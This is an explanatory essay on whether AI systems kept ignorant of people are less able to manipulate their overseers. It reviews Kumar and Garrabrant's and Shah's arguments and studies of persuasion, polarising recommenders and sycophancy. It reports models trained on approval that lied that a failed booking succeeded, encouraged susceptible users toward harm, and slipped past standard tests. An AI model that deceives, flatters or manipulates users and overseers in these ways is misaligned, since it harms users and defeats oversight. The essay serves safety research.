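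Lakin adds that the boundary stops making sense for an observer with a detailed scan of a person's brain and the means to simulate it, because the person would no longer look like an independent decision-maker. In the same dialogue, davidad considers requiring a system to treat humans as players with choices of their own, even if its model of their internals is good enough to treat them as part of the environment. LCDT uses a similar fiction when it holds people's decisions fixed. In both cases the designers require the thin representation, even though the system may have a more accurate one.

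The table counts manipulation by its effects, as Tarsney does.

| Design | What someone must represent | What the system could still do to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| LCDT | which nodes are people's decisions, and a fixed forecast of each | leave her uninformed, exploit her existing mistakes, or influence her through parts of the model that nobody marked |
| Behaviorist genie | what counts as modelling a person, and which simple models are acceptable | use any influence that a simple forecast of her behaviour reveals |
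| Boundary as a Markov blanket | her inside, her senses, her actions and her surroundings | lie, select facts that mislead her, or withhold information |
| Boundary as prediction error | the same, plus a model of how people normally respond to what they perceive | use familiar forms of manipulation, or withhold information |

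## Does ignorance about people protect them from targeted manipulation?

Suppose the hospital acquires a migration system that has detailed knowledge of databases but none of people. A very capable system might infer what people are like, perhaps because they were an obstacle to its getting more resources, but assume that this one does not. It still has an incentive to influence the engineer, because it scores only if she lets the migration finish. The designers of a behaviorist genie hope that ignorance of people will keep such a system from acting on this incentive, or at least from doing so effectively.

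In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue that researchers should put more effort into systems of this kind. They use "human model" broadly, to include anything a system learns from people's stated preferences, behaviour or approval, so even an accurate forecast of whether someone will approve a plan counts. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as looking at a plan and approving it. They worry that a system with a human model, which captures these procedures, will learn to satisfy them at the expense of what people want.

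They don't consider their arguments decisive, but they think designers should choose early between modelling people very well and not modelling them at all. This choice would rule against compromises such as a genie with a few approved models of human behaviour.

### Fooling people without knowing them

The case for ignorance starts from the claim that a psychological model of people makes them easier to fool. A system that wanted to hide its activities or manipulate its overseers could use the model to predict what mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook, and how they would react to its actions. Suppose the migration system could mention the lost records in any of twelve places in its report, and the engineer would miss them only in the appendix. A system with a model of how she reads would choose the appendix. A system without one, choosing at random, would have a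 one-in-twelve chance of picking it, and any other choice would probably end the migration.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests how much a persuader gains from knowing what its target believes and values. In the paper's game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose proposal A over proposals B and C. The persuader knows how each proposal would affect three things that the target may care about, such as the safety of language models and the speed of their development. The target knows only some of these effects and at first prefers C, but would choose B if it knew them all. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others that favour B, much as the migration system kept the lost records off its first page.

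In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the rest it had to ask or guess. The persuaders were human volunteers and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. There were three kinds of target: a program that answered questions truthfully, volunteered nothing and responded only to relevant facts; people who acted on assigned values; and people who acted on their own values. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

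| Target | o3, told the target's views | o3, not told | Human, told the target's views | Human, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own values | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

When o3 didn't know the program's views, it persuaded the program only about as often as revealing facts at random would have. Not knowing people's values didn't protect them to the same degree. Moore and colleagues took the conversations o3 had with people whose values it didn't know, and calculated what the program would have chosen after each one. In the games where people were assigned their values, the program would have chosen o3's proposal 2% of the time, while the people chose it 51% of the time.

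People probably made o3's ignorance about them less of a handicap by being helpful. They could volunteer what they wanted to know, and o3 asked them only 0.4 questions per game about their knowledge and values, compared with 4.7 when it faced the program. It also gave them many facts without much regard to which ones they lacked. When two proposals looked equally good, the program stuck to its first choice, while a person could choose the one the persuader favored at no apparent loss.

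The rise from 43% to 94% suggests that knowing the target's views may still help a lot. But those figures come from only 23 and 18 games, and the difference is no longer statistically significant if the researchers include games they had excluded. Also, not all of this persuasion was manipulation. The people with assigned values never made a worse choice than the program would have made after the same conversation, and in 19% of games they made a better one.

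Larger studies also suggest that knowledge of the individual adds little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), giving a language model information about the person it was talking to made it more persuasive by 0.43 percentage points on average, and no form of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence worked better, making it 27% more persuasive than a basic instruction. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than generic ones in one of two studies, but appeals tailored to the wrong sort of reader did worse than generic ones in both. So a persuader with a mistaken model of someone may do worse than a persuader with none. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which messages matched to people's personality or values beat generic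 ones, and one in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters after it received demographic information about its opponents.

At most, all these systems lacked information about a particular person. They had learned from human writing how people generally argue, what reassures them and what they tend to overlook. The experiments therefore give the hospital little reason to think that the engineer is safe because the system has never heard of her. They don't show how well a system would do if it knew nothing about anybody, and such a system could hardly have held the conversations. They may also understate what a system with a detailed model of a person could do, since knowing her age or political views is much less useful to a manipulator than knowing that she reads only the first page.

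### One mistake away from manipulation

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about ordinary programming errors. They would like any system close to the intended design to be safe, since the first powerful system will probably not be quite what its designers intended. They argue that if the intended system has accurate models of people, some similar systems are dangerous because they could use the same models to manipulate people.

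Suppose the migration system drafts several reports, predicts how much the engineer would know about the lost records after reading each one, and is supposed to send the draft that would leave her best informed. If a programmer reverses one comparison, the system uses the same predictions to send the draft that would leave her worst informed. With the same mistake, a system that fills in a fixed template might list the week's events in reverse order, which she would notice.

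The essay gives a more extreme example, in which a bug makes a system pursue some objective without limit and with the wrong sign. It would be better for that objective to concern abstract puzzles than human preferences, because a system that had learned exactly what people want could pursue the opposite. Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind who has debated these questions with Garrabrant, doesn't find this example compelling because it assumes that designers will put a mathematical description of human values into a general-purpose optimiser and never be able to correct it. However, he agrees that human models make manipulation easier.

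A reader objected that the argument from closeness would also rule out reasonable projects. Suppose a police data scientist trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, so that the detectives can spend their time on those. The model would contain information useful to someone planning the perfect crime, but nobody would advise the department to abandon the project on the grounds that its model is too close to a criminal mastermind.

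This is a good objection to treating knowledge as dangerous by itself. A burglar could describe imaginary burglaries to the police model until it predicted that one would go unsolved, but the model doesn't search for plans or carry them out itself. The migration system already compares possible reports by their predicted effects on the engineer, so a bug only has to change which effects it searches for to make it manipulative. How close a system is to manipulation therefore depends on what it can do as well as what it knows. This closeness is a much stronger reason to keep human models out of systems that choose actions by their consequences than out of systems that only make predictions.

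### When approval is good evidence

Another argument concerns how much people can learn by looking at a system's work. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine using an advanced AI system to design the mass transit network for a new city. The system's designers aren't sure it is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from an invented city and then on data from stranger ones. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking network, with supporting arguments and measurements. The designers have to decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

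Kumar and Garrabrant think the decision should depend partly on whether the system models people. If it doesn't, it can only aim at the reviewers' approval by designing a good network, so a design that looks good probably is good. If it does, the design may be suited partly to carrying passengers and partly to impressing reviewers. The reviewers can't easily tell how much of the design serves each purpose, because they can only assess it with the same judgement that the system has learned to satisfy.

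Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that half of the designs are good and that reviewers approve 90% of those. They also approve 10% of the bad designs if the system knows nothing about reviewers, but 60% if it has learned what reviewers like to see. The share of approved designs that are good is then

ignorant system: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 90%

system that models reviewers: 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

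Both systems design equally good networks, and the reviewers approve more of the second system's work, yet their approval is worth less.

Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence between the work and the audit. They compare it to an exam. Marks are a fairly good measure of what students know if they study the subject, but increasingly measure how good they are at passing exams if they study past papers instead.

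Shah agrees that making audits less independent increases the risk, but thinks getting the system's design right matters far more. He also questions whether the ignorant system is possible. Reviewers check whether a transit network meets people's preferences, so a system that reliably passes review must have some information about those preferences, which is already a kind of human model. Kumar and Garrabrant concede much of this. They note that a transit network is for people, so the task is hard to specify without describing them, and that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about its designer.

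But knowing that passengers dislike walking two kilometres to a station doesn't help a system get a bad design past its reviewers, whereas knowing that the reviewers never check maintenance costs does. The audit argument therefore only requires the system to be ignorant of how the people checking its work make mistakes. This would be harder to arrange than it sounds, because passengers and reviewers have a lot in common. A system that knows how tired commuters behave could guess that tired reviewers skim.

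### Rejecting and rebuilding

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even complete ignorance doesn't make an audit fully independent. If the transit system produces a flawed design and the reviewers notice, they will reject the design and try to fix the system, repeating this until they no longer see anything wrong. This process selects for designs that look sound to them, including bad designs that happen to fool them, even if no version of the system knows that the reviewers exist.

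Repairs can make this worse. Suppose the first version of the migration system has ten faults and the engineer can detect six of them. She reports those six, the supplier fixes them, and she approves a system with only the four faults she can't detect.

Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than that of a system that tests its own ideas against a model of its reviewers, because rejections by real people happen less often. To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose that one careless report layout in a thousand would fool the engineer. If the hospital rebuilt the system ten times, with a different layout each time, there would be about a 1% chance that any of the ten would fool her:

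1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

A system with an accurate model of its overseer could test ten thousand layouts on that model before sending her anything, and would almost certainly find one that worked.

However, the comparison depends on people rejecting systems only occasionally. The supplier in the earlier example, which kept the report template that led to the fewest stopped migrations, would apply much more pressure if it tried thousands of templates. Training on human ratings applies far more still, because it can adjust a system after every batch of judgements. A system that knows nothing about the engineer can't search for the engineer's weaknesses, but the people who build and select the system may accidentally do the search for it.

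### Watching for thoughts about people

Garrabrant later said that the essay had probably failed to convey his main reason for avoiding human models. He had come to think that the problem was with oversight. In a 2021 conversation with Shah, he explained that a system that models people is close to one that manipulates them, in that an overseer examining their internal workings would struggle to tell them apart. He thinks they are also close in a separate sense, which is how likely the first is to turn into the second.

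Garrabrant thought that with perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might learn to tell whether a superintelligent system is thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system that reasons about people is doing so legitimately or trying to manipulate them. He therefore wanted to restrict the subjects a system could think about. It might be allowed to think about transistors, quantum computers or brain scanners, and its overseers would treat any thought about people as a warning sign. This would flag many harmless thoughts, but he could accept that as long as the permitted subjects were enough to do something important.

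The hospital example shows why the finer distinction is difficult. Suppose an inspector finds that the migration system predicts that the engineer won't read the appendix. Both a considerate system and a manipulative one would need this prediction, the first to move the mention of the lost records to the first page and the second to leave it in the appendix. The inspector therefore has to find out what the system does with the prediction. If the system were supposed to have no model of the engineer, the prediction alone would show that something had gone wrong.

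This version of the argument avoids the objection about the police. An inspector who found a forecast of unsolved crimes in the police model would know its purpose, because the model has only one use for it. The refined argument applies where a system could use the same knowledge either to manipulate people or for a legitimate purpose, and its reasoning is too complicated to follow. There, ignorance makes the system worse at manipulation and also gives the overseer something simpler to check, namely whether the system has the knowledge at all.

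The check doesn't exist yet. Garrabrant compared it to a method for making credit scoring less discriminatory, in which engineers test whether they can work out an applicant's race from the last layer of a network, then train the network so that they can't. He wanted a similar but much better method for thoughts about people. Such thoughts could be measured by mutual information, which is how much the system's internal state reveals about people. He thought this was only roughly the right idea, and that the right one might not have been invented. Another participant in the discussion considered mutual information too weak a criterion, presumably because almost anything made on Earth reveals something about people.

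Someone else asked about a system that reasons about agents in general. It might plan an attack on whoever was running it without knowing that they were human, and an alarm for thoughts about people could miss this. Garrabrant found such reasoning worrying too, though less so than reasoning about people, and Shah agreed that it should probably be forbidden. But Garrabrant wasn't sure that a system could do anything very powerful without reasoning about agents, and he said a lot of plans would fail if it couldn't.

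### What the task and the feedback reveal

Shah prefers to treat knowledge of people as a matter of degree. He thinks how much a system models people depends mainly on its task. A system that designs transistors will mostly learn about transistors, even if people rate its work, while a system that sells things will learn about customers however its designers train it. He therefore favors using AI for science and manufacturing over using it for marketing and recommendation. This requires no new theory and would keep many systems from learning much about how to influence people.

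During the conversation, Garrabrant persuaded Shah that feedback matters as well. If designers score a physics system only on whether its answers are right, the scores can contain very little information about people. If they also judge how it reasons, their judgements reflect what people find clear, sensible or suspicious, which the system can then learn. Shah guessed that such feedback might increase a physics system's information about people tenfold, though he said he had made up the number. For a marketing system it might add 1%, because the task already requires so much information about people.

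A system that learns from feedback on its reasoning may learn how to please the people who give it. The most obvious remedy is to stop giving that feedback, but this removes a safeguard. Designers who judge only results may get a system that reaches the right answers by a dangerous process that nobody understands or would have approved. Garrabrant didn't claim to know which risk is greater, but he argued that they are different enough to deserve separate work, and that few people were working on systems that don't model humans.

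Shah was more optimistic than Garrabrant about overseeing a system's reasoning, which seems to be their main disagreement. He expected the system to learn something about its overseers but thought they could watch it well enough to prevent manipulation. If so, depriving it of feedback gives up a good safeguard to avoid a manageable danger. But if Garrabrant is right that overseers can't tell honest reasoning about people from manipulative reasoning, their feedback may teach the system to produce reasoning that looks honest. Shah thought a complete plan based on oversight was at least a hundred times more likely to work than one based on ignorance, though this estimate covered usefulness as well as safety.

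His argument about usefulness is that people have to select the behaviour they want from an enormous number of possible behaviours, and every piece of information about what they want narrows the choice. The most useful systems will be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most information of this kind, so they will understand people well. A developer who keeps a system ignorant accepts a limit on what it can do that competitors may not accept. The limit might be acceptable for the migration system, since copying records takes little insight into anyone. Explaining to the engineer why 400 records are missing takes more insight, because the system has to fit the explanation to her, and the understanding it needs for that would also let it fit a lie to her.

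### Learning science without learning about people

Garrabrant's plan requires systems that are good at science without having learned it from people. Programs had already learned Go by playing against themselves, and he hoped something similar might work for mathematics or physics, at least for problems that a computer could solve by trying every possibility given unlimited time. Shah agreed that this would sometimes work, and gave the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. But he said he would probably bet against training a system this way to reason well about science in general, because learning general reasoning from humans is so much easier than rediscovering it through something like evolution.

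So far Shah would be winning the bet. The leading mathematical and scientific systems of 2026 are mostly general-purpose language models. Developers first train them to predict a vast amount of human writing, then train them further, partly on problems whose answers a program can check. This further training is close to what Garrabrant wanted, since a program's verdict on a proof contains almost no information about people. But it starts with a network already trained on millions of arguments, apologies and advertisements. The o3 model, which persuaded so many people in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, is a model of this kind. The models learned about people and learned to reason from the same text, so developers found no need to teach the two separately.

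The bet was about what is practical and leaves open whether ignorant systems would be safer. Mathematics also suggests another way to get the independent audit that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted. Knowing everything about human weakness doesn't help a system get a false proof past a program that checks every step. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, but this is usually much less work than judging the proof. A program that compares the hospital's two databases has the same advantage. The independence comes from the checker, so the system being checked doesn't have to be ignorant.

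No such program can decide whether a transit network would suit a city, or whether a report has left the engineer with a fair picture of the migration. The audit has to rely on human judgement for these tasks, so a system's ignorance about the judges would be most valuable here. But a system can hardly do these tasks well without knowing something about people.

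## Can training produce manipulation without a model of its target?

Suppose the migration system has again put the lost records in an appendix. It may have planned this, using a model of the engineer to predict that she wouldn't read that far. Or its training may have rewarded it whenever a migration finished, and migrations tended to finish after reports with long appendices. In that case, the system tried different reports, and training selected the ones that influenced people.

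A system that manipulates by planning needs a model of its target, and with a good model it can manipulate a stranger at the first attempt. Selection can produce manipulation without such a model, but it requires many attempts on similar people and feedback on which attempts worked. Training can also select for planning if systems that plan get better results, so knowing that a system learned by selection doesn't settle whether it now plans.

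### Flowers that deceive bees

Selection can produce elaborate deception in organisms that have no nervous system. Orchids of the genus *Ophrys* get male bees to pollinate them by imitating the mating signals of female bees. *Osmophore Structure and Labellum Micromorphology in Ophrys speculum (Orchidaceae)* describes how these flowers combine a nearly perfect copy of the female's sex pheromone with a petal that looks and feels like her. Mating signals differ between insect species, so each kind of flower attracts males of only one species or a few close relatives. This is targeted manipulation in the sense used here, because selection has fitted the signal to the weaknesses of a particular group.

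Orchids whose scent drew more bees left more offspring, and over many generations the scent came to match what the bees respond to. No orchid had to represent a bee for this to happen. If the bees' preferences changed, the orchids could adapt only over further generations.

Selection also needs an existing trait to act on. In *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008) looked for alkenes, often the key compounds in the false pheromone, in 20 related orchid species. They found at least traces in 18, including species that don't practise sexual deception, and concluded that the ancestors of *Ophrys* already produced alkenes, which selection then turned into a lure.

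### A recommender that polarises its users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) simulated a news recommender that starts with no information about people. It shows each of five users 30 articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. The users have different tastes. For example, the "strong left" user initially clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others.

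Some field studies have found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people, and the simulation includes a simple version of this effect. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, their probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum of 0.75. The same happens in reverse to right-wing users, while centrists don't change.

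Suppose the factor is always 1.1. Seven right-wing articles are then enough to take the strong left user from 0.4 to the maximum, and the recommender can expect these totals:

left-wing articles only: 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks

seven right-wing articles, then left-wing ones: 7 × 0.1 + 23 × 0.75 = 17.95 clicks

Annoying the user early on therefore pays, as long as enough articles remain to recover the lost clicks.

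The recommender learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a situation, and each entry in the row estimates how many clicks the recommender will get from then on if it now chooses a particular source. After each recommendation, the algorithm moves the relevant entry towards

click now (1 or 0) + 0.999 × best entry in the next row.

While trying out sources, the recommender sometimes shows a left-wing user several right-wing articles. The user then clicks on left-wing articles more than usual, which raises the table's entries for those later situations. The next updates carry this increase back to the entries for showing the earlier right-wing articles, so the table comes to favour polarising the user, although the update rule has no term for opinions.

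Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the trained recommender 10,000 times on each user. It mostly showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles in the first quarter, and their clicks revealed their leanings. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and showed centrists what they already liked. The pattern also appeared with four users whose tastes were not in its training.

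The recommender didn't need this strategy to do well. The researchers compared it with a crude rule that chooses sources at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to whichever has done best. This rule polarises users only by accident, yet it earned similar rewards. Even so, the recommender learned the polarising strategy each time they retrained it.

They also propose a definition that could identify such behaviour without requiring researchers to look for a representation of the user. A recommender exploits its influence if the same training would have produced different behaviour in a world where recommendations didn't affect preferences. Researchers can create that world in a simulation by switching off the polarisation, but they can't do this with real users. The simulation also can't be used to estimate how often real recommenders would find anything to exploit.

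### Is the table a model of the user?

Each row of the table corresponds to six counts of how many articles from each source the user has seen and how many they have clicked on. Before the last recommendation, there are about 1.6 million possible combinations of these counts. None of the counts is labelled as an opinion, and Kasirzadeh and Evans note that recommenders of this kind usually don't try to estimate opinions. But they also describe the record of past behaviour as an implicit estimate of the user's opinions.

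Suppose a user has clicked on three of five left-wing articles and none of four right-wing ones. The clicks suggest that the user is left-wing, and the number of right-wing articles shown indicates how far the polarisation has gone. Together, the counts seem to serve as a state variable for the person.

The table's entries fall well short of a psychological model. Each entry predicts the total number of future clicks, but it doesn't represent what the user believes or why a right-wing article would change those beliefs. If the designers started rewarding subscriptions instead of clicks, the recommender would have to learn new entries by trial and error, whereas a planner with a model of users' opinions could use the same model to work out a new strategy.

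Even the implicit estimate isn't necessary for manipulation. Imagine a recommender that can't see any clicks and has to follow a fixed schedule, which its designers chose because it earned the most in trials. Half its users are strong left and half are strong right, and the polarisation factor is again 1.1. Its average totals per user are then

left-wing articles only: (12 + 3) / 2 = 7.5

seven right-wing articles, then left-wing ones: (17.95 + 5.1) / 2 ≈ 11.5

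Without polarisation, no schedule could average more than 7.5, so the whole gain comes from changing people. The schedule contains no variable for the user, not even a signal variable. It does worse than a recommender that can tell left-wing users from right-wing ones, and it makes right-wing users more extreme for no benefit. The record of clicks therefore helps the recommender target its influence, but selection can produce a manipulative schedule even if the recommender has no such record, as long as the clicks reach whoever chooses the schedule.

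### Persuasion without planning over minds

Language models learn from human writing, so experiments on them can't test a system that has no information about people. But they can show whether a model that persuades people uses what it has learned about them to plan.

*Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduced the persuasion game described earlier, in which the persuader must reveal two particular facts and withhold others. When the target's views are hidden, a persuader that plans would ask what the target knows and values, work out which facts would change its choice, and reveal only those. Human persuaders scored 11% higher than OpenAI's o1-preview when they had to find out the target's views, but the model outscored them when it was told those views.

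In the later experiments, o3 likewise did worse than humans against the scripted program when it didn't know the program's views, and no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. Moore and colleagues calculated how often such a persuader would win. Of the nine facts in the game, two are needed to win, two ruin the attempt and five don't matter. A persuader that makes *n* random disclosures, possibly repeating itself, wins with probability

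(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both harmful facts, and the bracket is the chance of then including both useful ones. The result peaks at about 7.5% with six disclosures, compared with 6% for o3. The model asked fewer questions per game than the humans and revealed about twice as many facts.

This approach worked much better against people. In the games where people acted on their own values, o3 persuaded 66% of them across both conditions. The same conversations would have persuaded the program only 12% of the time. o3 revealed about five facts per game whether or not it knew the person's views. In one conversation, it seemed to try to change what the person valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades through rhetoric and familiar arguments, without planning over the target's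 mental states.

The human persuaders apparently did much the same. They persuaded 45% of people in these games, but the same conversations would have persuaded the program 4% of the time. They had shown with the program that they could work out a target's views when they had to, but they seldom did so with people, who were easier to persuade.

These results are good evidence that a persuader can succeed without working out what a particular person thinks. They are weaker evidence that o3 couldn't plan over mental states. It won most of its games against the program when told the program's views, so it could use a description of a mind once it had one. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that its failures might come from difficulty planning several steps ahead or tracking information, or from being used to more cooperative partners. If o3 relies on learned associations between what people say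 and which arguments work, those associations are also a rough representation of people in general.

### Planting beliefs by moving people around

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, tested planning more directly. They gave language models a list of beliefs that characters in a simulated building should end up with. The models could move characters and objects between rooms but couldn't talk to the characters. For example, to make Liam wrongly believe that a file is in the break room, a model could put the file there while he watches, send him out, and then move it.

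Other tasks involved beliefs about beliefs, or combined up to three such goals. The researchers tested six models on 600 tasks, and 40 people did 15 tasks each. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that required producing a false belief and was the only model to beat the human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next best model, succeeded in about 48% of them. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

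GPT-5 succeeded in these tasks by arranging what each character saw. A habit of speech that happened to work couldn't have done this, so the experiment is better evidence for planning than success in conversation is. However, the characters went wherever the model sent them and believed whatever they had last seen, so the model only had to track who had seen what. That takes state variables for the characters but little modeling of their psychology. In the persuasion game, by contrast, o3 had to discover hidden values by asking questions. The two findings are therefore compatible, and since they also concern different models, they don't establish a general limit on what language models can plan.

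Slater and colleagues also asked the models questions about the beliefs in each task. In 74 of the false-belief tasks, GPT-5 brought about the required beliefs but answered at least one question about them wrongly. In another 62, it answered every question correctly but failed to bring about the beliefs. An inspector who relied on such questions would therefore miss some of a system's ability to influence people's beliefs. The researchers warn that the models may be using shortcuts. GPT-5's results varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a military base, than people's did, which may be a sign of this.

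### Training on users' approval

The persuaders in these experiments were instructed to influence someone. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead tested whether a model would learn to manipulate people if training rewarded it only for winning their approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made replies like the approved ones more likely, and the researchers repeated the process with the updated model.

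In one scenario, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and disliked being told about it. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of going. In another scenario, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. Some approved when it encouraged them, and others preferred sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users approved of encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users while behaving well with everyone else.

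Some invented approval rates show why this is the expected result of selection. Suppose that susceptible users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of sensible advice 30% of the time. For the others, the figures are 10% and 70%. If 2% of users are susceptible, overall approval is

encourage everyone: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%

encourage nobody: 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 69.2%

encourage only susceptible users: 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.7 = 70.4%

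A model with no information about individual users would earn the most reward by encouraging nobody. Manipulation increases its reward only if some cue separates the 2% from the rest. In most of these experiments the cue was a description of the user's character, such as gullible or dependent on the therapist, but Williams and colleagues got the same result when the description didn't mention gullibility. The cue has to correlate with susceptibility, but the model doesn't need to understand why those users are susceptible.

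A model's ignorance of individual users protects them less when they all have the same weakness. None of the users could see the booking tool, so the model could lie to all of them. Williams and colleagues make a similar point about the paid annotators who usually rate a model's replies. The model generally knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. The hospital's engineer is more vulnerable than an annotator if the system sees her name or emails.

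The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It often expressed a willingness to manipulate users, nearly always for their own good. This looks like planning, but training hadn't involved written reasoning, and the model justified whatever behaviour had earned approval, even if it had to misread the user's situation. It could therefore have been rationalising habits that training had selected. Williams and colleagues point out that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its reply, so it can't show whether the model was planning or rationalising.

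Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which was harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to identify the manipulative models. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the therapist scored no differently from the original model, because the tests didn't contain the cues that triggered its behaviour.

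### Flattery from real feedback

A milder version of this happened with real users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main chatbot model, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal. OpenAI had not intended this behaviour.

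Other developers have run into the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a chatbot on predictions of when users will react to a reply with "Love". The predictions were accurate, but the developers found that they mainly captured positive tone, and recommend combining them with separate checks on facts and safety. The developers make these predictions and use them only in training, so the chatbot does not need to predict what users like.

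*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training on human preferences increases flattery if flattering replies are more common among a model's highly rated replies than among its replies in general. Suppose a model drafts 100 replies to people who have made a mistake, and 20 of the drafts agree with the mistake. If 4 of the 10 highest-rated drafts agree with it, training on those 10 pushes the rate of agreement from 20% towards 40%. The condition involves only what the model already tends to write and how people rate it, not whether the model represents those people.

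As with the orchids' alkenes, selection amplifies something that was already there. A language model is trained on a lot of human flattery before anyone rates its replies, so selection has to produce less new behavior than it would in a system with no exposure to flattery.

### Does predicting the audience help?

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come close to comparing selection with and without a model of the target. They had two small language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters, who chose between two versions of each. In one training method, they kept the version most of the audience preferred and trained the model to write more like it. In the other, they also trained the model to predict what each character had thought of both versions.

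The table gives the percentage points by which the trained models exceeded a 50% win rate against their untrained versions, averaged over the two models.

| Task | Trained on winning messages | Also trained to predict the audience's thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.17 | 3.23 |
| Elections | 3.29 | 3.96 |
| Social media | 4.13 | 4.97 |

Most of the gain came from selecting the winners, and learning to predict the audience added a little. In 520 of 925 comparisons, real people preferred sales pitches from a model that had also learned to predict the audience over pitches from its untrained version.

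Training also made the messages less honest, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content in two models, and both training methods increased it in nine of the ten cases. In one model's social media posts, for example, the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% after training on winning messages alone, and to 4.8% after training on audience predictions as well. The exception was the other model's posts, where disinformation fell from 7.8% to 6.6% with the first method and 5.5% with the second. Predicting the audience thus had no consistent effect on honesty.

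The comparison is limited because both models had already learned about people from human text. They may have been able to predict much of the audience's reaction before the extra training, which would have left little for that training to add. A model that can predict a reaction also may not use the prediction when it writes.

### What language models represent about their users

Researchers can investigate this by changing a model's internal representations and seeing whether its behaviour changes. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, suspected that models flatter people because they assume people want reassurance. They asked several models to describe what a user wanted. For questions about personal conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in their descriptions.

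The researchers then looked for these assumptions inside two Llama models. For each assumption, such as that the user wants emotional support, they found a direction in the network's activity that predicted how strongly a model would make that assumption. Adding a multiple of that direction to the activity while the model writes strengthens the assumption, and subtracting it weakens it. Weakening the assumption that users wanted emotional support or validation generally made the models less likely to validate whatever users had done. This lowered a measure of overall quality by at most about 10%, whereas suppressing flattery directly could lower it by more than half.

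This suggests that some flattery depends on something like a state variable for what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues hedge the causal claim because the directions might instead capture features of the user's wording, or something else that affects both the assumption and the reply. The intervention also leaves in place the rest of what the model has learned about people. It had only weak and inconsistent effects on another kind of sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's factual mistake.

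Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that agreeing with factual mistakes has less to do with pleasing the user than with updating on claims in the context. They asked four recent models questions that the models could answer correctly, but added a claim supporting a wrong answer. The claim often changed the models' answers when it came from the user, but it had more effect when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as an expert. In another test, the researchers told the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's mistake still had about the same effect, so the models don't seem to have been agreeing to win approval.

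Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a user's stated opinion swayed all seven of the models it tested, while the user's stated level of expertise made no significant difference. First-person claims also changed the models' internal activity more than claims about what someone else believed. A model can respond to "I believe" in this way without representing anything else about the person who wrote it.

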